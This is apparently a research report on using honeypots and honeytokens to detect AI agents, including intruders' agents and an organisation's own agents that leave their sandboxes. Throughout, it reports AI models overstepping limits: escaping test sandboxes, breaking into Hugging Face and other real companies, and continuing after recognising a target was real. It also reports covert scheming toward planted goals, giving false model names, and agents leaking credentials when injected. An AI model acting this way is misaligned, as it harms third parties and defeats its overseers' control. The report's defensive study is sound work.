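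Some of those may not have been AI agents. In one session, the attacker followed the planted text but took a median of 4.3 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think a person was probably typing. Another session, which they counted as passing both tests, had a median of 1.72 seconds, right at the limit. If the text test wrongly flagged one attempt in a million, it would have produced about 17 potential agents by December 2025 even if no real agent had attacked. Reworr and Volkov say the method needs larger trials to check for false positives.

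### What the counts leave out

The honeypot may also have missed agents that read the planted text and ignored it. Reworr and Volkov's test agents followed the most effective style of message every time, but agents running newer models are more likely to recognise it as a trick. *Say Shibboleth* tried the same style of message on agents running five models from 2026. In the 21 runs that gave a fair test, every agent recognised the message as a prompt injection, and 12 concluded from it that the machine was a trap. The agents still sent 27 replies to the planted request over 30 runs, all with false or empty answers. Palisade's honeypot looks for any reaction, so it might still detect some of these agents.

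AI agents were almost certainly a tiny share of the traffic to these servers up to the end of 2025, even if the honeypot missed most of them. If it had missed 99 of every 100 agents, the true number would be about 1,400, or one in every 12,000 attempts.

That finding is weak evidence about attacks on real organisations. Automated password guessing can greatly inflate the total, and one address made 156,368 attempts. The honeypot also protected nothing valuable. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that attackers who pursue better-protected systems may use methods their honeypot doesn't capture. An agent with a list of targets, as in the Claude Code campaign of September 2025, has no reason to visit an unknown server. Palisade's confirmed count stayed at three that year.

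Reworr and Volkov also aimed to count only agents that act on their own. If a person asks a chatbot to write an attack program and then runs it, the honeypot records an ordinary script.

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that companies reported in autumn 2026 fall into these gaps, and none of the attackers described here needed to connect to a stray login server. According to Chee, Palo Alto Networks described a human attacker who used AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours, a job that would have taken several people about two weeks. Microsoft reported that AI had cut the time hackers need to steal data and spread through a network from days to minutes. Criminals with little programming knowledge used AI to build EvilTokens, a paid service for planning phishing emails. It affected 10,000 organisations in 120 countries before Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September.

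The autumn reports and Palisade's counts can both be accurate, because the counts in the table end in December 2025, seven months before the release of the attack program ARTEX. However, the reports come mostly from companies that sell security products, and they describe individual cases and faster attacks but don't measure the share of all attacks that involve AI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents, which would provide a far broader sample than ten addresses.

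### Naming the model behind an attack

A defender who knows that an intruder is an AI agent may still want to know which model it runs on and which software, called the harness, controls it. Investigators sometimes depend on the attacker's mistakes to learn this. In a campaign that *Say Shibboleth* cites, Palo Alto Networks identified the model and harness from logs and settings that the attacker had accidentally exposed.

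*Say Shibboleth*, which Reworr also worked on, describes decoy services that ask an agent for information before giving it something it wants. A service might offer passwords but first require the name of the agent's model, as if this were a routine technical detail, and then a written justification. If the agent gives a plausible name, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. A separate decoy identifies the harness from technical habits, such as how long it waits for a slow reply.

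| What the researchers tried to identify | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model, from 15 candidates, using name and writing | 90–92% |
| Model, from 15 candidates, using writing alone | 36–54% |
| Harness, from 4 candidates | 92% |
| Model, when agents had orders to give a false name | 8% |
| The same, after the researchers changed how they treat names | 79% |

A random guess among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing contains useful evidence. But most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their real names. When the researchers told six models to lie, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs.

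The recovery to 79% may be too optimistic because it depends on the writing test, which was unusually accurate in that experiment. The test was right 81% of the time for these six models even when they had no orders to lie, compared with an average of about 53% for the same models in the main tests. All the attacks in the smaller experiment had the same goal, which may have made the writing easier to match.

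The main tests covered seven kinds of task, including finding weaknesses, stealing data and getting in unnoticed. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above when the system's writing samples didn't include the kind of task or the harness being tested. An earlier system, Trace, identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it had only seven models to choose from and a single scenario.

Every attacker in these tests was an AI agent on a private network, so the results can't show how often the system would mistake a person for a model. The researchers also left out some of the most capable proprietary models because their safety restrictions made them unsuitable for the attack tasks.

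A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the system identified the model as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although the researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness. Asking for a name can therefore reveal a model for which the defender has no writing samples. The researchers describe such findings as sparse, and outside the laboratory there is usually no way to check the answer.

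### Decoys that revealed an agent

In a few cases outside the laboratory, decoys have provided the evidence of an AI agent. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of fake AI services that looked like exposed company systems. Attackers tried to run their own AI models and agents on these services at someone else's expense. Some connected ready-made hacking agents, one of which was aimed at a live website.

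In these cases, the agents were trying to use the decoys as the language model that would plan their attacks, rather than attacking the decoys themselves. This could give a defender an unusually good view, because an agent has to send its instructions to the model it relies on, while a login server receives only the resulting commands.

It is still unclear how common this is. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the same network, but that total includes ordinary attacks on the software. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, gives a more detailed breakdown for 14 similar decoys, which received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only checked what the decoys offered, such as which models were available. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, ever sent a request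 to generate anything, and many of those may have belonged to people trying out a free chatbot.

Even a real AI agent that connects to a decoy is not always an attacker. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that someone included a decoy AI server in a service offering "free" models. The decoy then received a coding agent's session, including its history and file contents. The agent's owner may only have wanted a free model.

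In a more conventional case, a researcher planted instructions for AI agents in the pages of a honeypot website and within hours recorded a 19-minute session of 58 requests, according to a summary on daily.dev. The visitor switched between several tools, took fake credentials from hidden comments and changed its approach partway through. This behavior looks like an agent's, but the evidence is indirect. The requests came in bursts but averaged one every 20 seconds, so a rule based on average speed could have classified the visitor as human.

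Researchers put all these decoys on the open internet to study attackers. In none of these cases did a decoy inside a company's network warn staff about an AI intruder in time to stop it. This may have happened without being reported, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their decoys.

### An agent that nobody sent

No public honeypot project has reported catching an agent that had no human attacker behind it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. Security tools other than honeypots detected it. The attackers were two new OpenAI models whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing with their safety restrictions relaxed. According to McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, the models escaped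 the test environment and broke into Hugging Face because the answers to the test were there.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and connect related ones. By then, the agents had collected credentials and apparently spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. A fake credential among the real ones might have raised an alarm earlier, but nobody can test that now. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes the attack as loud and says existing detections caught it. The case shows that an agent acting without human direction can be easy to notice, but it provides no evidence for or against decoys.

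The incident also shows how hard it is for a victim to recognise such an agent. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but its first disclosure still treated the intruder as an attacker's tool. The company didn't know which model was involved and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. Only a statement from OpenAI, days later, established where the agents had come from. A honeypot operator usually has much less evidence. The fast session that Reworr and Volkov describe contained 37 timed responses. If one of Palisade's 14 detections had come from an agent that nobody sent, the data would not have revealed it.

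OpenAI was better placed to recognise its own agents, and it had an early warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about suspicious activity, which responders traced to the agents. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. A decoy might have given them clearer evidence, but they would still have had to act on it.

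## Can honeytokens reveal an organisation's own agent going out of bounds?

An organisation that runs its own AI agents knows which model each one uses, what task it has and which files and machines it needs. It can therefore put a honeytoken where the task gives the agent no reason to look. If an agent reads the token, the organisation can look up which one it was, whereas the operator of a public honeypot has to work out whether a visitor is a person, a script or a model. The organisation then has to find out why the agent read it.

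Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider an agent out of bounds by definition if it touches a decoy outside its scope. The decoy has to sit where a straying agent would plausibly find it but legitimate users have no reason to go, and these requirements can conflict. A fake password in a folder that nobody opens will cause no false alarms, but it probably won't catch a straying agent either.

The decoy model weights that Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest meet both requirements fairly well, because a model trying to escape would look for them and most other agents have no reason to touch them. AI companies are in the best position to set traps for their own models, and Google DeepMind has proposed honeypots for this purpose, according to Tracebit. But an agent told to free disk space might still move the decoy because it is a huge, apparently unused file. Touching a decoy proves that an agent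 has left its scope only if somebody has defined that scope and checked that the decoy lies outside it.

Honeytokens also cover only the places where somebody planted them. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post about decoy credentials for one's own agents, points out that an agent with an unusual configuration may look for its credentials elsewhere. In most of the 2026 cases of agents overreaching that the Coalition for Secure AI lists, the agent used network access it already had, by design or by mistake. A honeytoken outside the sandbox would have missed any agent that had no need to leave the sandbox.

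### Tempting agents out of a sandbox

Anthropic uses an evaluation called Siren to measure how often agents leave their sandboxes during routine work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that each scenario puts an agent in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help to finish the task. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the tasks come from software development or IT operations, and that the item outside may be a file, a login credential or a service that looks like the internet. Many scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, but the agent never receives permission to leave.

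The test has 26 environments and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. It runs inside a second, secure sandbox with no internet access, so an agent that leaves the first sandbox can't do real harm.

The most recent of the six Claude models tested reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios. Anthropic separately counted "misaligned use", meaning use of outside material that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The recent models did this in 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for the earlier Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the safeguards in its released products, so these figures are not estimates of everyday behavior.

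The two sets of figures show that an alarm might reveal little about an agent's intentions. Misaligned use accounted for at most about 8% (1.6/21) of any recent model's excursions, and possibly as little as 2%. If a honeytoken caught every excursion by these models, every alarm would correctly indicate that the agent had left its sandbox, but fewer than one in twelve would involve misaligned use, even by Anthropic's own definition.

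Training may explain much of the improvement between models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a Wired report in which O'Rahilly says that Anthropic added training material on following rules during such tasks, and that this "could be a driving factor". If that material resembled Siren's scenarios, the low rates might not carry over to other kinds of temptation, which would be a reason to keep tripwires even for a model that does well in the test.

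### Stopping an agent at its next request

The software around an AI agent's model runs the commands the model issues, adds their output to the record of the session, and sends that record to the model as the next request. If a command displays a file containing a honeytoken, the token will be in that request, where the organisation can detect it.

Anthropic's business customers can use honeytokens with "inference hooks" to reveal when their own agents go out of bounds. The hooks, described in Constantin's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (2026), let a security team inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it, so the team can hold back confidential data. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 2026) proposed using the hooks to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or leave their sandboxes.

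*Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how this works. The organisation registers each honeytoken as a string of text to refuse. When the hook finds that string in a request, it returns an error instead of passing the request to the model. The agent can't continue, because it needs the model to choose its next action. Retrying the request should also fail, because the token is still in the session record.

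An agent that reads a conventional fake password but never tries it goes unnoticed. The hook responds earlier, as soon as the text is on its way to the model, even if the agent never tries the password. However, it covers only the organisation's own traffic. An intruder's agent running on somebody else's account, or a model that had copied itself elsewhere, would go unnoticed unless it used the password.

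The hook also acts only between steps. It finds the token only after the command that displayed it has finished, so blocking the next request does not undo anything that command did. The hook would stop an agent in time if it read a forbidden file in one step and tried to copy it out in the next, but not if it did both in a single command.

Anthropic suggests several places for honeytokens:

- directories that lie outside the files a sandbox shares with the agent
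- the stores where server software keeps its keys
- network services that no agent's task requires
- the names of servers on which agents should never run

The last of these is a good choice because programs often display the name of the machine they run on, so an agent on the wrong server could trigger the block without opening any bait. Anthropic recommends random strings of at least eight characters, short enough to survive when software cuts off long output. Eight random letters and digits have about 218 trillion possible values (62^8, counting capitals separately), so a given string will almost never appear by chance.

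Anyone who learns a token and gets it into the organisation's prompts can block those requests until the organisation replaces the token. A block can also spread within a team of agents. The error message contains the token by default, so if a subagent triggers the block and its parent agent copies the error into its own next request, the hook blocks the parent too. This is useful if the whole team has gone out of bounds, but one subagent's mistake could also halt a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic warns that the parent agent may try to work around the error.

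### Replaying 1,753 sessions

Anthropic tested the method on 1,753 recorded Siren sessions, of which 1,294 contained an escape. A honeytoken would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those 1,294 sessions, or 93.4%. In 11 of the 1,209, the model had already seen secret material before the block. Counting those as failures leaves 1,198 timely blocks, or 92.6%.

The remaining 85 escapes are those in which no honeytoken appeared in the text sent to the agent's model. This kind of honeytoken detects only reading, so it misses an agent that acts outside its sandbox without reading anything the defender planted there.

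Those misses may not be spread evenly. The 26 environments had an average of about 50 escapes each, so two environments where honeytokens never worked could account for all 85. In that case, honeytokens would give almost no protection in sandboxes like those two and nearly complete protection in the rest. An organisation could learn little from the average about which to expect, so it would need to test its own set-up.

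The replayed sessions also look unusual, because agents escaped in 74% of them, compared with 21 to 32% for the recent models in Siren's main results. Many of the sessions may have come from older models or from particularly tempting scenarios. A model that leaves its sandbox only occasionally may go to different places when it does, so the 93% might not apply to it.

The count of 1,294 escapes may also be too low, because the researchers recorded an escape only when a separate tripwire outside the inner sandbox went off. The 93% is therefore the share of escapes detected by one kind of tripwire that another kind would also have caught. The researchers probably missed few escapes, since they built the environments and knew where the weaknesses were, but a company planting honeytokens around its own systems would not have that advantage.

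A replay is still reasonable evidence about the first block, because the hook does nothing until it finds a match, and until then the recorded agent behaved as it would have with the hook in place. The replay provides no evidence about what happens after that, because the recorded agent never saw an error and carried on. An agent that was actually blocked might stop, try again, report the problem or look for another route, and its operators might restart it without asking why it failed. Only a live trial could show how often each happens.

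A live trial would also show how many honeytokens agents encounter while doing legitimate work in systems that change every day. The main difficulty is that it would need many runs, because serious cases are rare outside tests designed to produce them.

### Three months without an alarm

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives some idea of how rarely agents go out of bounds. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. At that rate, a live trial would need more than two million runs to observe 100 such cases, which helps to explain why researchers use deliberately weakened sandboxes instead.

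The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

The earliest incidents date from April 2026, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months when the company started its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, credits Anthropic with auditing itself and disclosing what it found, but adds that the timeline "leaves room for improvement".

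An alarm would have helped more in some of the three cases than in others. In four of the six runs, agents broke into the same company and obtained login details and several hundred rows of data. If those runs took place one after another, an alarm during the first could have prevented the other three break-ins. In another incident, a model spent many steps on the internet preparing to publish malicious software, then published it, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An alarm at the model's first outside connection would have left time to stop it before it caused any harm, while an alarm the following morning would only have shortened the clean-up.

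The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped on its own. An early alarm would have prevented that break-in too.

This is good evidence for early alarms but weaker evidence for honeytokens. The models got out through an open connection, and everything they reached belonged to other people, so Anthropic could not have planted decoys there. A honeytoken at the edge of the test network would have helped only if the models read it. A simple alert for any internet connection from the test machines would have caught all six runs, because those machines were not supposed to be online. Anthropic lists checks on internet access and live monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have helped. By September it had added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, as Abdullahi reported in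 *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (2026).

The victims could have used decoys, though. At least two of the intrusions involved collecting login credentials, and a fake credential among them might have alerted a company that instead learned of the break-in from Anthropic.

### Why did it leave?

An agent that sets off a tripwire may have gone too far in trying to finish its work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions models that "helpfully" left a sandbox to complete a task, and notes that more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Such an agent has the goal its operators gave it, but its methods can do as much damage as those of an agent with a different goal.

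When an agent sets off a honeytoken, someone else may have directed it. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that contained a harmful request among ordinary instructions. The agent sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. If the credentials had been honeytokens, nearly every attempt would have set off the alarm, even though the agent was following its user's instructions.

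The same exercise led to a real use of a honeytoken. When the researchers shared the prompt in the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The researchers then added a canary string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. A match would have shown that an agent had come into contact with dangerous text. That warning is as useful as one about an agent leaving its scope, which a match would not have shown because reading the chat was part of the agent's job.

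An agent may also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In the three incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise. The models differed in how they reacted to signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 considered that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. The newest model, an internal research version, recognised that its target was real and stopped. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued each time.

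Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. That fits the facts, since all the models were trying to find the flag, but the case of Opus 4.7 is less clear. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic was also judging its own models, largely from the reasoning they wrote down. It has talked to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

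Pausing the agent is sensible in every case, but what the organisation does next depends on the explanation. It might rewrite the agent's instructions, remove malicious text from the files the agent reads, correct a test environment or withdraw the model.

### Finding out why

Investigators can start by searching the session record for a hijacker's instructions, which a hijacked agent has usually read in a prompt, a file or a web page. The agent's written reasoning may also show that it believed it was in an exercise, though an agent that hides its aims may leave them out. Its actions after going out of bounds can help explain why it did so. Using a password to finish the assigned task suggests overreach, but copying model weights to an outside server is hard to explain that way. Blocking the agent early leaves less of this behaviour to examine.

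Investigators can learn more by repeating the session with one thing changed. If the agent left to get a missing file, they can supply the file and see whether it still leaves. If they suspect a hijack, they can remove the suspicious text. If the rules were vague, they can state them plainly. Faisal reports evidence from Siren on several changes of this kind.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on reaching outside |
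|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about failure | At most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that gives broad authority or asks for a thorough search | Down 23–26 points in five of six models |
| Add a tool for reporting problems with the sandbox | Down 7–33 points |
| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its limits | Down 68–96% |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on actions | Down to 0–3.7% of scenarios |

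In most of these cases, the agents therefore seem to have gone out of bounds because their instructions were unclear. An agent determined to do so for its own ends would have little reason to stop just because the rules were listed, unless it feared getting caught. With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models.

Clear rules also make a honeytoken more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one agent in a thousand is misaligned and that it touches a honeytoken in half its sessions. If ordinary agents with vague instructions touch it in 30% of theirs, a touch raises the chance that the agent is misaligned from 0.1% to only about 0.17%. If clear rules reduce the ordinary rate to 2%, a touch raises that chance to about 2.4%. That is a much stronger reason to investigate, but the most likely explanation is still that an ordinary agent made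 a mistake.

*AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper, comes closer to separating a hidden goal from overreach. The researchers placed honeypots, here meaning realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal, in four codebases in real use. They gave models conflicting goals through instructions or planted documents, then varied the details. The presence of a goal, the strength of the threat to it and the scope of the task strongly predicted how often a model schemed, meaning that it covertly acted on the goal. Urgency had little effect, which matches Siren's result for deadlines. Having a goal mattered more than which goal it was, and even "promote mechanical pencils" produced substantial scheming.

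This shows that a model's goals, and not only the demands of its task, can lead it to trigger a honeypot. But the researchers knew the goals because they had given them to the model. After a real alarm, investigators would have to guess the goal from the agent's behavior, and they could not simply remove it to see whether the behavior stopped.

Investigators also need many reruns, because agents don't behave the same way every time. If an agent touches a honeytoken in a quarter of its sessions under the original rules, ten reruns with clearer rules would produce no touches about 6% of the time even if the change made no difference. If it touches one in only 1% of sessions, investigators need about 300 clean reruns to reach similar confidence. They also have to assume that the agent doesn't recognise the reruns as a test.

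## What do these defenses cost, and how often do they raise false alarms?

Finding out why one agent touched a honeytoken can take hundreds of reruns. The cost of a decoy therefore includes investigating its alarms as well as planting and maintaining it. For the cheapest decoys, the investigations can easily cost more than planting and maintenance combined.

### From a fake password to a full imitation

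Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate the costs of six decoy systems in US dollars.

| Decoy | What it consists of | Set-up | Each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Fake credentials and files | $50 | $1,200 |
| Thinkst Canary | Ready-made fake servers, routers and other devices | $600 | $4,000–5,000 |
| Palisade's honeypot | A simulated login server adapted to detect AI agents | $8,000 | $2,000 |
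| T-Pot | A ready-made bundle of simulated services | $300–2,200 | $13,000–14,000 |
| High-interaction login server | A complete Linux system that intruders can use while researchers watch | $67,000–115,000 | $61,000–120,000 |
| Amazon's MadPot | Tens of thousands of sensors across Amazon's cloud | $5–15 million | $11–30 million |

These are rough estimates, not figures from the operators' accounts. The honeytoken figure of $1,200 a year presumably covers an organisation's whole set of tokens, because at $1,200 per token, the two million that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants to deploy would cost $2.4 billion a year.

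Staff time probably explains most of the high-interaction server's extra cost. Renting a Linux machine is cheap, but $61,000 to $120,000 is roughly the cost of a skilled employee, and someone has to supervise intruders with full use of a real system. The researchers ran this server to learn how people behave after breaking in. A defender who only wants an alarm can get one for 1% to 2% of the price.

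Besides raising alarms, MadPot runs the malware it collects in an isolated environment and can turn the results into protective rules for Amazon's customers within 30 minutes. The exact number of sensors isn't public, but if there were 20,000, each would cost about $550 to $1,500 a year, so the total cost would be due more to the number of sensors than to the price of each one.

Decoys can also waste the time of people doing ordinary work. *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several kinds of deception, describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers approving loans. They could earn a larger commission by improperly passing a customer to a private lender. When fake applications made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all the misuse. This kind of decoy can catch someone who misuses access they already have, which a fake file in a forbidden folder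 can't do. But few organisations would accept one fake task in every five for their staff, or pay for AI agents to process that many.

### Imitations run by language models

A language model can serve as a honeypot by imitating a whole application, without giving an intruder a real machine to take over. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured what this costs by having five inexpensive models imitate 16 web applications while four AI agents attacked them. The attackers sent these honeypots an average of 78.5 requests, compared with 30.7 for simple honeypots that followed fixed rules.

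On average, the attacking agent cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypot. This is an average of ratios, so a few expensive attackers could account for much of it. But an attacking agent running on Gemini 3 Flash cost less than the honeypots that ran on Gemini or Claude models.

The comparison is partly unfair to the honeypot, as Vero and colleagues point out. The honeypot called its model for every request and had it reread the whole conversation each time, while the agents could write a short script that sent many requests at once. Storing earlier replies would reduce the cost. But much of the traffic that reaches honeypots on the open internet comes from simple scanners, which use no language model and cost almost nothing to run. A honeypot that used a model to answer all of them would cost more to run than the scanners. Inside a private network, where hardly anyone should contact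 a decoy, the model would rarely run and would cost very little.

Slow replies are another drawback. The five models took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds to answer a typical request, and attackers repeatedly said the delays made them suspicious. A faster model with stored replies cut the delay to 0.2 seconds, but the attacker then recognised the honeypot 79% of the time, compared with 50% when the same model wrote a new reply to every request.

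### Why organisations have treated decoys as optional

If a set of honeytokens costs about $1,200 a year, price alone can't explain why so few organisations use them. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026), a security specialist who likes the technology, blames a shortage of attention. Security teams have to fit decoys in alongside a long list of required tasks, and Zeltser has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys.

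Industry analysts made similar points. Josh Zelonis of Forrester said in 2018 that companies saw deception tools as one more thing on the network to deal with. In 2019, Augusto Barros of Gartner advised buyers to check vendors' claims about the hours needed to maintain them. Mike Privette listed five leading vendors in 2021, and larger companies bought four of them that year and the next. Decoys then became a feature of broader products for managing accounts or protecting data.

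Putting decoys last makes some sense, because a company without working monitoring gains little from alarms that nobody reads. Even a small trial can involve several parties. When FDD tested decoys at a small nonprofit for one week in June 2021, it worked with the nonprofit's IT vendor, security vendor and head of security.

Buyers have also had little independent evidence. The NCSC has been trying to provide some through trials with 121 British organisations and 14 providers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the NCSC found that providers used terms inconsistently, impartial advice and case studies were often missing, results were difficult to measure, and decoys needed constant adjustment. The five findings it published include no detection or false alarm rates, so they are more useful for planning a deployment than for judging whether one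 works.

CISA's guide suggests ways to start using decoys at low cost. Chris Butera of CISA told Starks that decoys can be "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity", and that organisations can make their own honeytokens. Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*, reports that CISA advises organisations to use free security tools or ones they already own. The guide suggests starting with simple measures, such as a fake administrator password or a spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a monitored drive. Drawing intruders into a controlled environment to study them comes later, because it requires isolated machines, good logging and skilled staff who can manage the legal and practical risks.

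Zeltser thinks AI strengthens the case for decoys, since attacks are faster and companies now have AI agents of their own to watch. Tracebit raised $20 million in March 2026, which suggests that investors agree. But AI has also given security teams many other urgent problems, and Zeltser doubts that deception will become standard this time either.

### One bad session in 10,000

Consider a hypothetical organisation whose AI agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one of which goes out of bounds. Its decoys catch 93% of such sessions, about the rate Anthropic found when it replayed recorded sandbox escapes. Suppose that 0.1% of innocent sessions also touch a decoy. On an average day, the organisation gets

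- 1 × 0.93 = 0.93 real alarms
- 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alarms.

With 0.93 real alarms and about 10 false ones a day, only about 1 in 12 alarms is real. If only 1 in 100,000 innocent sessions touches a decoy, false alarms fall to 0.1 a day and about 9 in 10 alarms are real, even though the decoys catch bad sessions at the same rate. Real alarms outnumber false ones only if fewer than about 1 in 10,750 innocent sessions touch a decoy, a threshold close to the rate at which agents misbehave.

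Real misbehavior may be rarer than this. In Anthropic's review of its own evaluations, about one run in 23,500 involved unauthorised access to real systems. If misbehavior were that rare, only 1 alarm in 26 would be real at the higher false alarm rate, and about 8 in 10 at the lower one. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for security alarms generally in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which Kahlhofer and colleagues cite.

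The false alarm rate also largely determines the cost. If a person needs half an hour to check each alarm, ten false alarms a day take about 1,800 hours a year, roughly a full-time job. At the lower rate, they take about 18 hours. The honeytokens might cost $1,200 in either case.

### What researchers have measured

*Evaluation of deception-based web attacks detection* reports a test of decoys in a working web application. Its 258 regular users set off no false alarms in seven months. In a separate experiment with 150 participants, the decoys detected attackers.

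That is a good result, but the study is too small to establish a rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Even if all 258 people had used the application every day, it would have covered only about 55,000 user-days. With no alarms in that many independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 per user-day. The trials also weren't fully independent. If false alarms come mainly from a few unusually curious people, the relevant sample size is 258, and up to about 1% of users could be that curious without one appearing in the study.

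There is less evidence for other decoys. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) proposes a system of fake passwords but leaves measuring false alarms and disruption under real conditions to a future trial.

An organisation with many agents could measure its own false-alarm rate fairly quickly by running decoys for a month that send alerts without stopping anything. At 10,000 sessions a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 300 false alarms in that month, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about three. The organisation would need to repeat the test after giving agents new tasks or models.

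### Agents that open everything

AI agents may set off more false alarms than people because they open more files. Suppose ten of a company's million files are decoys. Someone who opens one file at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening a decoy. An agent that opens 100 files has about a 0.1% chance, which is enough to turn the good case in the example above into the bad one. An agent that opens 10,000 has about a 10% chance.

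A decoy outside an agent's permitted area should be much harder to touch by accident than one inside it. But agents often search whole directories for a word, and the results can include a honeytoken the agent wasn't looking for. A check on the agent's requests that responds to the text alone would count this as a touch.

Some of the bait CISA recommends for catching people could also attract legitimate agents. An agent preparing a report on project results has good reason to open "Project_Metrics.xlsx". CISA also suggests an alert for any use of PowerShell, a Windows command tool, on computers whose users don't normally need it. That alert will raise false alarms if those users start working with agents that run PowerShell commands for them. A legitimate agent may even choose bait over the access it already has, as one of Ghifiardi's did.

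The organisation could exempt trusted agents from the alarms, as it might exempt a backup program that copies every file. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also remove the tripwire for the agents it was meant to watch. Telling agents which files are fake would also weaken the tripwire, because a misaligned agent could avoid those files. Moving decoys away from where agents work is safer, though it may also make a straying agent less likely to come across them.

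Defenders can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more than one touch. Systems that use fake passwords traditionally raise an alarm the first time someone tries one, according to *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023), but they can require several attempts. If touches were independent, requiring two would cut a 0.1% false alarm rate to about one in a million. But touches are far from independent for an agent that searches everything, because a search that displays one decoy will probably display the next. Waiting for a second touch would also give a misaligned agent more time.

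### Pause first, shut down later

Even an alarm that is usually false can justify a quick response. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping a bad session prevents, and *C* the cost of stopping an innocent one. Stopping the session pays on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*H*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

When 1 alarm in 12 is real, interrupting the agent is worthwhile only if the harm a real alarm would prevent is at least about 11 times the harm the interruption causes. When 9 in 10 are real, it only has to be about a ninth as large. Pausing a coding agent for five minutes disrupts little, so the organisation could do it automatically in both cases. Deleting its work, withdrawing the model or halting an agent that helps to run a water plant is far more disruptive, and an alarm that is wrong 11 times out of 12 is a poor reason to do any of these.

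Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with limited, easily reversed measures. In his system, a client that uses a fake key loses access for 15 minutes, and a later version renews the block after a new alert. But the block still expires if the client does nothing suspicious for a while, even if nobody has investigated the first alarm. An organisation worried about a patient misaligned agent should probably keep the agent paused until a person has investigated, which is practical only if false alarms are rare.

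A limited response also requires knowing exactly which agent to stop. Ghifiardi notes that blocking a network address can cut off other clients that share it. If all of a company's agents reach a service through one address, a single false alarm could stop them all.

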